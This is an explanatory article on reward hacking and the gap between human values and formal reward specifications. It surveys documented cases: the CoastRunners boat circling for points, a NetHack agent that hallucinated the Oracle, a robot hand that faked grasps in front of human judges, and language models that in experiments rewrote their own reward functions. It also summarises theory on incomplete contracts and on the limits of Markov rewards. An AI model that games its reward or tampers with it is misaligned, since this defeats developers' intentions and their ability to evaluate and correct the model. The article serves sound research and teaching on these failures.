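# The gap between human values and formal reward specifications

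## What a reward specification is and how it comes to be hacked

A reward specification is a written rule that assigns a score to what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Developers use these scores to train and test systems. Training favors whatever behavior scores highest, and that behavior sometimes defeats the rule's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking and have documented it in game-playing programs, simulated robots and, more recently, language models that write code and use software tools.

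A specification is any written statement of what a system should do, such as a rulebook, a suite of software tests, or a reward function. The intended values of the people who set an objective are everything they care about in the outcome, including what they never stated. The specification gap is the difference between those values and what the specification contains.

### Reinforcement learning

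Much of the research on reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy, π, is the rule for how it acts in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … Optimization adjusts the policy to increase its expected return, J(π), and optimization pressure is how strongly this process selects for high reward. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward has no effect on that selection. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for leaving a maze and 0 at every other moment, with no discounting. Its return is the same whether it leaves in a minute or a day, so training does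 not favor speed. A designer who wants speed has to include it in the reward, for instance by subtracting a point for every step inside the maze.

### From values to measurement

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an example that later writers often cite, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went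 the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Several steps separate what people value from the number that an agent receives, and something can be lost at each one. People value many things, and a designer wants something particular from one task. The designer writes down a criterion for it, and an instrument or program measures whether the criterion is met.

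When people reduce their values to a single task, they leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 26 cases of unexpected AI behavior, describes an agent that learned to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor. The agent held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists on the project had thought impossible. It did this by using coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again, and the team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it. Everyone involved had wanted the reactor to stay intact from the start, but the task they gave the agent was only to keep the plasma stable.

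Writing the task down as a reward loses more of what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. A fuller criterion would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The CoastRunners reward failed at the same step, because it gave points for hitting targets instead of for finishing the race.

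Measurement can fail even when the written criterion is sound. In one training task in the dungeon game NetHack, the agent must reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that reached an unprecedented 40 percent success rate without leaving the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every creature on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a creature beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the success check used only appearances. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the game counted the targets correctly.

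*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a shorter version of this chain for policymakers. It calls the designer's full wish the ideal specification, the objective built into the system the design specification, and the resulting behavior the revealed specification. Often the behavior first exposes the loss, and noticing it can take a while. Amazon built a tool that gave high ratings to résumés resembling those of its past hires, using resemblance as a stand-in for being a strong candidate. Its engineers discovered only after several months that the tool was marking down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

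Theorists usually reduce this to two functions. The true reward is a hypothetical function that scores outcomes exactly as the intended values would. The proxy reward is the function that training optimizes in its place. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call the two functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

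Terminology is not settled. Many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, use "specification gaming" as a synonym for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) ties reward hacking more closely to exploits of the reward signal or the evaluation machinery. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and uses "specification gaming" for what they do after release.

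### Failures that resemble reward hacking

A boat that runs aground with a handful of points has failed at both racing and collecting points, because it is too weak to optimize its objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show this kind of failure in an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in a set order. When they flipped its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Better training is a natural remedy for weakness, but it can make reward hacking worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

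Goal misgeneralization is harder to tell apart from hacking. Here the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result.

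The score at the moment of failure distinguishes the two. The boat in the lagoon scored high on the function that trained it, whereas the CoinRun agent scored low. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, which had learned by following an expert, also scored low when it failed. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following that partner as its own reward fell further below zero.

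The definitions leave some room for judgment. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues require low reward and goal-directed behavior, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, they don't formally define how low the reward must be. A system can also have both problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a designer who specifies a goal imperfectly and a system that then generalizes it badly.

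Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes this process as typically including a program that computes the reward, the sensory data that feed it and sometimes a way for users to update the program. An agent might alter the program, the feedback that trains it or the information it receives. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to maximize the score directly. The CoastRunners boat did not tamper with its reward, because it earned every point under the rules of the game.

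Researchers disagree about how to classify tampering. Everitt and colleagues keep it separate from the gaming of a reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and find the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering whenever its effects show up in the state. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that it can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Some cases are hard to classify. In one experiment with human judges, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object when it had not. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate human feedback, but the hand also controlled what the judges saw, which is close to tampering with the input. The distinction matters to engineers mainly because fixing a gamed reward requires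 a better rule, while preventing tampering requires protecting the reward from the agent.

Language models have tampered with their reward functions in experiments, though rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a study in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward functions, which their training had never included. They did so less than 1 percent of the time in environments held back from training. Neither retraining on honest behavior nor training for harmlessness eliminated the tampering entirely. According to the review, the sequence of tasks was artificial and may not arise naturally.

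### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues sort cases of reward hacking by whether the fault seems to lie in the reward or in the environment, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Two of their examples come from the same set of small battles in the game StarCraft II. In the first, which looks like a flawed reward, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' shields as well as their health. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again. In the second, which looks like a flawed environment, agents walked out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the edge of that area. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed the case as a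 flawed reward if the researchers had instead added a penalty to the reward.

Researchers made both repairs in a hide-and-seek experiment. The teams played in a space without edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and penalized agents for leaving it.

The mathematics of the return explains why the two faults are hard to separate. Skalse and colleagues write the expected return as a sum over all pairs of a state s and an action a:

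J(π) = Σ F(s, a) × R(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy does so. The designer chooses R, while the environment determines which patterns of visits are possible. An exploit requires a state-action pair with a high reward and a way to keep visiting it, so changing either the reward function or the environment can remove the exploit.

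Suppose, for illustration, that a lap of the boat's course passes 40 targets worth one point each, that the lagoon yields 3 points every ten seconds, and that a run lasts ten minutes. Circling earns 180 points and finishing earns 40. Changing the environment so that targets stay down once hit would have ended the circling, because the lagoon would be worth only 3 points in total. Changing the reward to one point for finishing and none for targets would also have ended it, because the lagoon would be worth nothing. Because either change would have worked, Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification.

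### Specifications now in use

Developers today score AI systems with much more than hand-written reward functions.

- **Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The score is the share of tests that pass, or 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.
- **Proof-checker contracts** state in formal logic what a program may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. The score is 1 if the checker accepts a proof that the program meets the contract.
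- **Learned reward models** are neural networks that predict human judgments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out the method: train a model on users' feedback, then use its output as the reward for the agent.
- **Grading rubrics** list criteria with points attached. A person or another model marks each criterion, and the score is the total.
- **Written constitutions** set out general principles. A model judges which of two responses fits them better, and developers typically train a reward model on those judgments.

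Reward models and model judges can also be hacked. A team at OpenAI trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the language model then steered every story the team started toward a wedding party. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a model learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model judge. In their system, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first began to add comments that falsely described its trivial puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeler.

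Some hacks break a rule that a program can check. In the *Countdown-Code* (2026) testbed, hacking means altering a file, which a simple comparison of the file before and after exposes. This is a syntactic violation. The boat's circling was a semantic violation because it followed every written rule but defeated the purpose of the race. *Countdown-Code* also stresses that such behavior requires no strategic deception. An imperfect reward and enough optimization pressure can produce it in an otherwise well-behaved model.

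Because the mechanisms of reward hacking differ so much, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining them into a single rate. Comparing models under one protocol is more informative. The review cites a test of models with access to tools in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on rewards encourages exploits, though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

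## Why written specifications leave out part of what people value

Some omissions are plain mistakes. Better rewards would have prevented the failures in CoastRunners and the block-stacking task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, consider such mistakes the less interesting cases. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", because even careful designers take most of a task's context for granted, hold conflicting values, and cannot foresee every situation. Sometimes the formal language cannot express what designers want.

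### Context that nobody states

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a thought experiment to illustrate unstated context. An elderly woman is trapped in a burning building, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, cannot go in to get her. The child owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes chosen outcomes more likely by resetting time whenever something else happens. Because the pump does not take instructions in English, the child scans a photo of the mother and sets the pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the sky, which satisfies the instruction because it moves her farther from the center.

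Forbidding explosions does not solve the problem. In Yudkowsky's next version, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The child never thought to exclude either outcome, because people discard terrible plans before they notice them. A human rescuer would discard the same plans, so "get my mother out of the building" sounds like a complete request. The child also cares whether the mother suffers burns or terror, whether the family dog survives, and whether anyone else dies in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, which he believes has a finite but long description.

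The story is about the goals an AI system would need to have, not what it could predict. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky rejects the common reading that advanced AI would fail to understand what people value.

The disaster also depends on how strongly the pump selects. The odds of a future are its ordinary odds multiplied by the chance that the pump accepts it. Suppose that a rescue by firefighters is ordinarily 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws the mother clear. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the pump is more than 10,000 times as likely to accept it. If the child had asked only for the mother to be outside within twenty minutes, with no bonus for distance, the most likely result would be an ordinary rescue, so leaving her survival out of the wish would probably do no harm.

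Researchers who tried to write common sense in formal logic had a similar difficulty with facts. A rowboat will carry people across a river only if it has oars, doesn't leak, and meets an endless list of other conditions. John McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. He illustrates it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle doesn't mention oars or rule out a bridge or a helicopter, but people understand that the boat works and that there is no bridge.

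McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to such conclusions. A program using it assumes that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the problem and common sense. It concludes that there is no bridge because nothing implies one, and that the boat works because boats normally do. These conclusions are conjectures, and McCarthy notes that a program might look for further facts before acting on them.

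A default of this kind is much riskier for values than for facts. It is usually safe to assume that an unmentioned bridge does not exist, but an unmentioned person or object may still matter, and a reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out.

### How people complete their contracts

People often give each other incomplete instructions, and the results are usually acceptable. This is the best objection to Yudkowsky's conclusion, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield examine why it holds.

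Economists define a complete contingent contract as an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts cover far less. Suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They may not have thought of these cases, or may have decided that covering them was not worth the effort. Parties also leave out conditions that a court could not verify, and sometimes postpone a decision until they know more.

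Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that most of these reasons have counterparts in AI. Designers save engineering time, fail to anticipate side effects, want things that no known method can teach, and plan to revise the reward later.

Leaving a goal out of a specification can even be the better design. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it may be wiser to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because a bonus would draw effort away from goals that are hard to measure. Similarly, designers might need to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed so that training does not sacrifice cooperation with other drivers.

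The main example in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After the robot is trained, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot earns points only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract contains nothing about vases.

The difference is that law and custom add terms to the written ones. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Courts settle disputes, and because both sides can usually predict the rulings, they are willing to sign a contract they know has gaps.

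In place of these institutions, an AI system would have to predict whether a community would judge an unlisted action wrongful in the circumstances, and count that judgment against the action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, a rule against breaking vases would be wrong if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed. But the rule might still be right if the vase were sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would harm their recovery. Learning one user's preferences would not be enough either, because norms belong to a group.

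Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require this. Language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing, now provide much of the ability to predict how people would judge an action. Getting a robot to act on those predictions is harder, because fines and lost reputation do not deter it as they deter a worker. Designers would have to build a penalty for predicted disapproval into its objective. The predicted disapproval would then be another proxy, and training could exploit its errors.

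### Values that conflict

Adding the missing context would not settle conflicts among the values themselves. In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri (2026) includes these conflicts in a broader argument against any method that turns human values into a formal object, such as a reward function, a written constitution or a model of people's preferences, and optimizes toward it.

Spizzirri's argument begins with David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Developers train reward models on records of which of two answers people preferred. Someone may choose an answer out of moral conviction, on a whim, to fit in with others, or because they misunderstood something, and the record looks the same each time. Spizzirri holds that more records cannot remove this ambiguity, because they show what people chose, not what they ought to choose.

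What people care about is a fact about them, even if it is hard to discover, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" does not rule out learning it from evidence. People's explanations, repeated choices and second thoughts all help distinguish a whim from a conviction. The gap does matter when designers decide whose values to follow, or whether to follow people's choices or their considered judgments. Designers cannot settle these questions from data, but they can state their answers openly as assumptions.

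Spizzirri replies that assumptions of this kind shift the gap without closing it. For example, some researchers assume that a person has an unknown utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and design AI systems to estimate it. Spizzirri considers this assumption an implicit and false value judgment.

Spizzirri calls it false because of value pluralism, an idea taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. A utility function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Giving both options the same number does not help. Suppose that neither of two careers is better than the other, and that a small raise in the first would still not make it better than the second. If both careers score 5, the first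 must score more than 5 with the raise, because the raise improves it. The function would then wrongly rank the first career above the second.

Spizzirri's practical example is content moderation, where freedom of expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy conflict. Similarly, a constitution that requires a model to be helpful and harmless leaves open which principle comes first in each case. The model's training determines this in a way that even the model's designers cannot easily inspect.

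Engineers can instead keep the objectives separate. They discard an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. Spizzirri considers this an improvement, but the system must still pick one option from the frontier. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks a higher-level rule for resolving conflicts does not help, because people disagree about those rules too.

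However, people also have to choose between conflicting values. A judge torn between justice and mercy must still pass one sentence, and nobody concludes that the judge has no values. Although pluralism rules out a specification that settles every conflict without loss, a specification could still exclude clearly bad options and refer the hard conflicts to a person or an agreed procedure. Spizzirri objects that asking a person about every decision would be impractical, and that majority votes suppress minority values. The first problem is smaller if the specification settles the easy cases. The second is a real drawback, although human institutions have it too.

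### Situations that the authors did not foresee

Spizzirri's last premise extends the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in formal logic. A program that reasons about actions needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged, such as that painting a box does not move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need to write close to 100,000 of these statements. The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened the problem into the question of how a system can determine which features of an unlimited world are relevant to its task.

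Spizzirri applies the problem to values, arguing that a fixed statement of values will not fit situations that the AI system itself brings about, because nobody could know in advance what would matter in them. Spizzirri distinguishes this from ordinary distributional shift, in which a system meets cases that its training data did not cover well. More data can correct an ordinary shift, but in Spizzirri's cases the concepts themselves change.

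Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the training did not distinguish them. Human raters cannot resolve this because they cannot reliably tell the difference. In another example, an assistant must obtain consent before important actions, but users grow attached to it and approve things they would once have refused. They have consented in the original sense, but perhaps not freely.

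These examples support a weaker conclusion than Spizzirri draws. People knew long before language models that a convincing explanation can be false. An instruction to give one's actual reasons would have covered explanations from language models too, even if nobody could check whether it was followed. Broad wording can therefore apply to situations its writers never imagined, although someone still has to interpret it.

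The more direct objection is that developers can revise a specification as the world changes. In the first version of *The Specification Trap*, from February 2026, Spizzirri answered that revision only turns a static trap into a moving one. A later version calls this the most important objection and accepts that it is partly correct, but Spizzirri still thinks current methods don't go far enough. Some developers replace the specification from time to time, while others keep adjusting the system toward a fixed objective. Escaping the trap would require a process that can also revise the concepts people use to express their values, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one.

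### Whether the premises compound

Each of these problems has partial remedies. Spizzirri's central claim is that the remedies undermine one another, because solving any one problem requires solving the others first. Learning values from data requires the data to converge, but people's values conflict. Weighing the conflicting values requires moral grounds that data cannot supply. Recording either solution requires concepts that keep the same meaning. In the first version, Spizzirri concludes that specifying values is "ill-posed" as a complete solution to alignment.

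The argument that specifying values is circular has gaps. A model can learn people's values even when they disagree, because it can represent the disagreement. If 60 percent of people put privacy before safety and 40 percent do the opposite, the model can record both groups. Weighing values does require a moral premise, but people can agree on one without deriving it from data. Specifications also need stable concepts, but developers can update a definition without first resolving every conflict of values.

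The problems make one another worse. A reward model that averages its raters' judgments hides their conflicts, and with every later revision, people must decide again how to weigh the conflicting judgments. This makes specification laborious and never quite finished, but it doesn't show that the task is ill-posed.

Spizzirri also claims less in the later version, which limits the argument to closed specifications. A specification is closed if its authors fix it and a system then optimizes against it but cannot revise it. Spizzirri concedes that a closed method nobody has thought of yet might avoid all three problems, and that frequent revision can keep the specification gap tolerable.

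The remaining question is largely one of speed. Spizzirri expects the most capable systems to get better at exploiting the gap faster than developers can close it. This prediction is plausible, but Hume's and Berlin's arguments do not establish it.

### What a reward for each step cannot express

People who know exactly what they want may still be unable to express it as a reward function. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, a single number that depends only on the current step, not on what came before. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives counterexamples to this hypothesis for Markov rewards, in environments with as few as two states.

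Suppose a warehouse robot alternates forever between two aisles and keeps either left or right in each. The owner wants it to use the same side in both aisles, so that workers know what to expect, but doesn't mind which side. The owner therefore wants left in both aisles (LL) and right in both aisles (RR) to be optimal policies, and the mixed policies LR and RL to score lower.

Let R₁ be the reward in the first aisle, where the robot starts, and R₂ the reward in the second. With a discount factor γ below 1, a policy that chooses side x in the first aisle and side y in the second has the return

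J(xy) = [R₁(x) + γR₂(y)] / (1 − γ²)

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two mixed policies, because each total uses all four rewards once:

J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL)

If LL and RR both earn the highest possible return, the two mixed policies must earn it too, because their returns add up to twice the maximum and neither can exceed it. Left and right are then both optimal in each aisle, so every combination is optimal. The owner cannot make both acceptable policies score even slightly higher than both mixed ones, because the two pairs must have the same total return.

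Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. They also describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they simulated. For each setting, most of which had four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. Expressible sets became less common as the acceptable policies grew more different from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, provided that the designer knows the environment. That knowledge matters because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both.

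Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies in the intended order, not only to put the best one first, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They find that, by this standard, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three common kinds.

The first kind combines several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. A designer might want safety to come first, with speed used only to break ties, but no weights give that ranking except in trivial cases. The same holds for maximizing the lower of two scores, or maximizing one score while keeping another above a minimum.

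The second kind is caution about risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 points on average. Economists represent this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can reshape the return this way across all possible sequences of steps, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it almost always is in practice. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

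The third kind concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a designer might require that a robot always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. For any one environment, the designer could list the states from which the robot can return and penalize the others. But that list would be wrong in a different building, and no single Markov reward works in all environments.

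### Which limits disappear when reward depends on history

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which assumptions the reward hypothesis needs. They start from preferences over whole histories, meaning everything an agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

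- **Completeness:** any two options can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility function u that scores every history. The designer can then make the reward for each step equal to the change in that score:

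r = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom only to obtain a reward that doesn't depend on the past. That axiom concerns how preferences between futures carry over when a step is added before them.

Allowing the reward to depend on history solves the warehouse problem. The owner can give the robot 1 point whenever it keeps to the same side as in the previous aisle. LL and RR then earn a point at every step after the first, while LR and RL earn nothing.

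A reward that depends on history can also express caution about risk. Suppose utility is the square root of total points. A certain 5 points has a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of 11 points or nothing has an expected utility of about 1.66. The designer can set the reward for each step to the increase in the square root of the running total. Bowling and colleagues handle an example of risk aversion similarly, by including more of the past in the state.

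Some limits remain because constraints on averages can violate two of the first four axioms, independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible while damaging an average of at most 1 item per day. A fast robot makes 10 deliveries and damages 2 items a day, while a slow one makes 4 and damages none. The company prefers the slow robot because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose either robot would run on only half the days, chosen at random. The fast robot would average 5 deliveries and 1 damaged item a day, which is within the limit, and the slow one would average 2 deliveries, so the company now prefers the fast robot.

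This reversal violates independence, so neither a utility function over histories nor a reward based on history can represent the company's preferences. The company could instead accept a different goal, with a large fixed penalty for every day on which damage exceeds 1 item. A reward that tracked the day's damage could express that goal.

Even a reward based on history cannot express incommensurable values, because they violate completeness, the requirement that any two options can be ranked or judged equal. It also cannot express an instruction about what the robot could do, such as staying able to return to its starting point. The same history can occur in a building where the robot could have returned and in one where it could not, and a reward based on history alone gives both cases the same value.

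Rewards that depend on history are hard to learn because, as Abel and colleagues point out, the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Bowling and colleagues add that computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. But a reward model that scores a language model's whole answer already uses history in this sense. The limits on Markov rewards also did not cause the failure in CoastRunners, since a better Markov reward would have prevented it.

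These results are sometimes contrasted with the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. The paper's examples are a squirrel that seeks food and a robot that works in a kitchen. Skalse and Abate cite a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who argue that some important aspects of intelligence require several separate rewards.

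The counterexamples do not refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, because it is about what produces intelligence, not whether a reward can express every goal. The hypothesis is also little help to designers who leave things out of a reward. A kitchen robot might become very intelligent by maximizing a reward for cleanliness, but the reward would still lack whatever the designer had left out.

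## When a gap between two reward functions can be exploited

Leaving something out of a reward does not always cause harm. Skalse and colleagues asked when it could. Two rewards are hackable in their sense if there is a pair of policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

A proxy reward function is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to two policies that differ in true value, or different scores to two that are equally good. The definition makes no assumption about the path that training takes, because the results of deep reinforcement learning are hard to predict.

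Two kinds of unhackable proxy are of little interest. A trivial proxy gives every available policy the same score, so training has nothing to improve. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other useful unhackable proxies exist.

### The cleaning robot

Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true values of cleaning these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the designer uses a simpler proxy reward of one point per room. The proxy causes trouble only if some set of rooms is worth more than a larger set. The most valuable room is worth 2, while the least valuable pair is worth 2.5. The most valuable pair is worth 3.5, while all three rooms are worth 4.5. Cleaning more rooms is therefore always better, so the proxy is unhackable.

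If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable. The attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone under the proxy, two points to one, but their true value is lower, 2.5 to 3. The proxy is safe only if the kitchen is worth no more than the other two rooms combined.

Leaving out a room can also be safe. If every room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for what a designer can omit. Even in this small example, the designer has to know each room's true value to compare sets of rooms.

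### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The safe examples assume that the robot's policy is deterministic, meaning it makes a definite choice about each room. They stop being safe if the robot can choose at random.

The attic, bedroom and kitchen again have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives one point per room cleaned. The robot cleans the attic with probability p and the kitchen with probability q, and its treatment of the bedroom stays the same. The attic and kitchen together contribute p + q to the proxy return and p + 2q to the true return. With both probabilities at 0.5, the contributions are 1 and 1.5. If p rises to 0.7 and q falls to 0.35, the proxy return rises to 1.05 while the true return falls to 1.4. The proxy return rises and the true return falls whenever the increase in p is larger than the decrease in q but less than twice as large.

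Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it must be equivalent. A set is open if any small change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, as do the set of policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting the choice to either of the last two sets therefore does not avoid the problem.

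The proof uses the fact that the return is a sum of visit counts multiplied by rewards. Each policy's visit counts define a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. The return is linear in these coordinates, so policies with equal returns lie on flat surfaces, much like contour lines on a map of an even slope. The proof then has three steps:

1. Take any two policies that tie under the first reward. Find two stand-ins inside the open set whose visit counts differ in the same direction, but by less. The stand-ins also tie under the first reward.
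2. Draw the surface of equal return for each reward through one of the stand-ins. If the surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the first return is higher and the second is lower. Because the set is open, some policy lies in that wedge, which makes the rewards hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore share one surface.
3. The other stand-in lies on that shared surface, so the stand-ins also tie under the second reward. By linearity, the original policies do too.

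The two rewards therefore have the same ties. Since they never rank a pair in opposite orders, they rank every pair in the same order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by comparing the directions in which the two returns rise fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, a small step can raise one return and lower the other. If they are the same throughout an open region, the two returns rank all policies identically. The argument also applies to simulator errors, so even with a perfect reward, an agent trained in an inaccurate simulator can improve there while getting worse in reality.

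### Why finite sets of policies escape

A finite set of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight deterministic ones, may contain no two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

For a finite set of policies, we can find a proxy reward that cannot be exploited by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which eventually reverses every strict ranking. Returns change continuously, so each strictly ranked pair of policies must tie before its order reverses. There are only finitely many pairs, so there is a first tie. The reward at that point has lost at least one of the true reward's distinctions between policies but reversed none.

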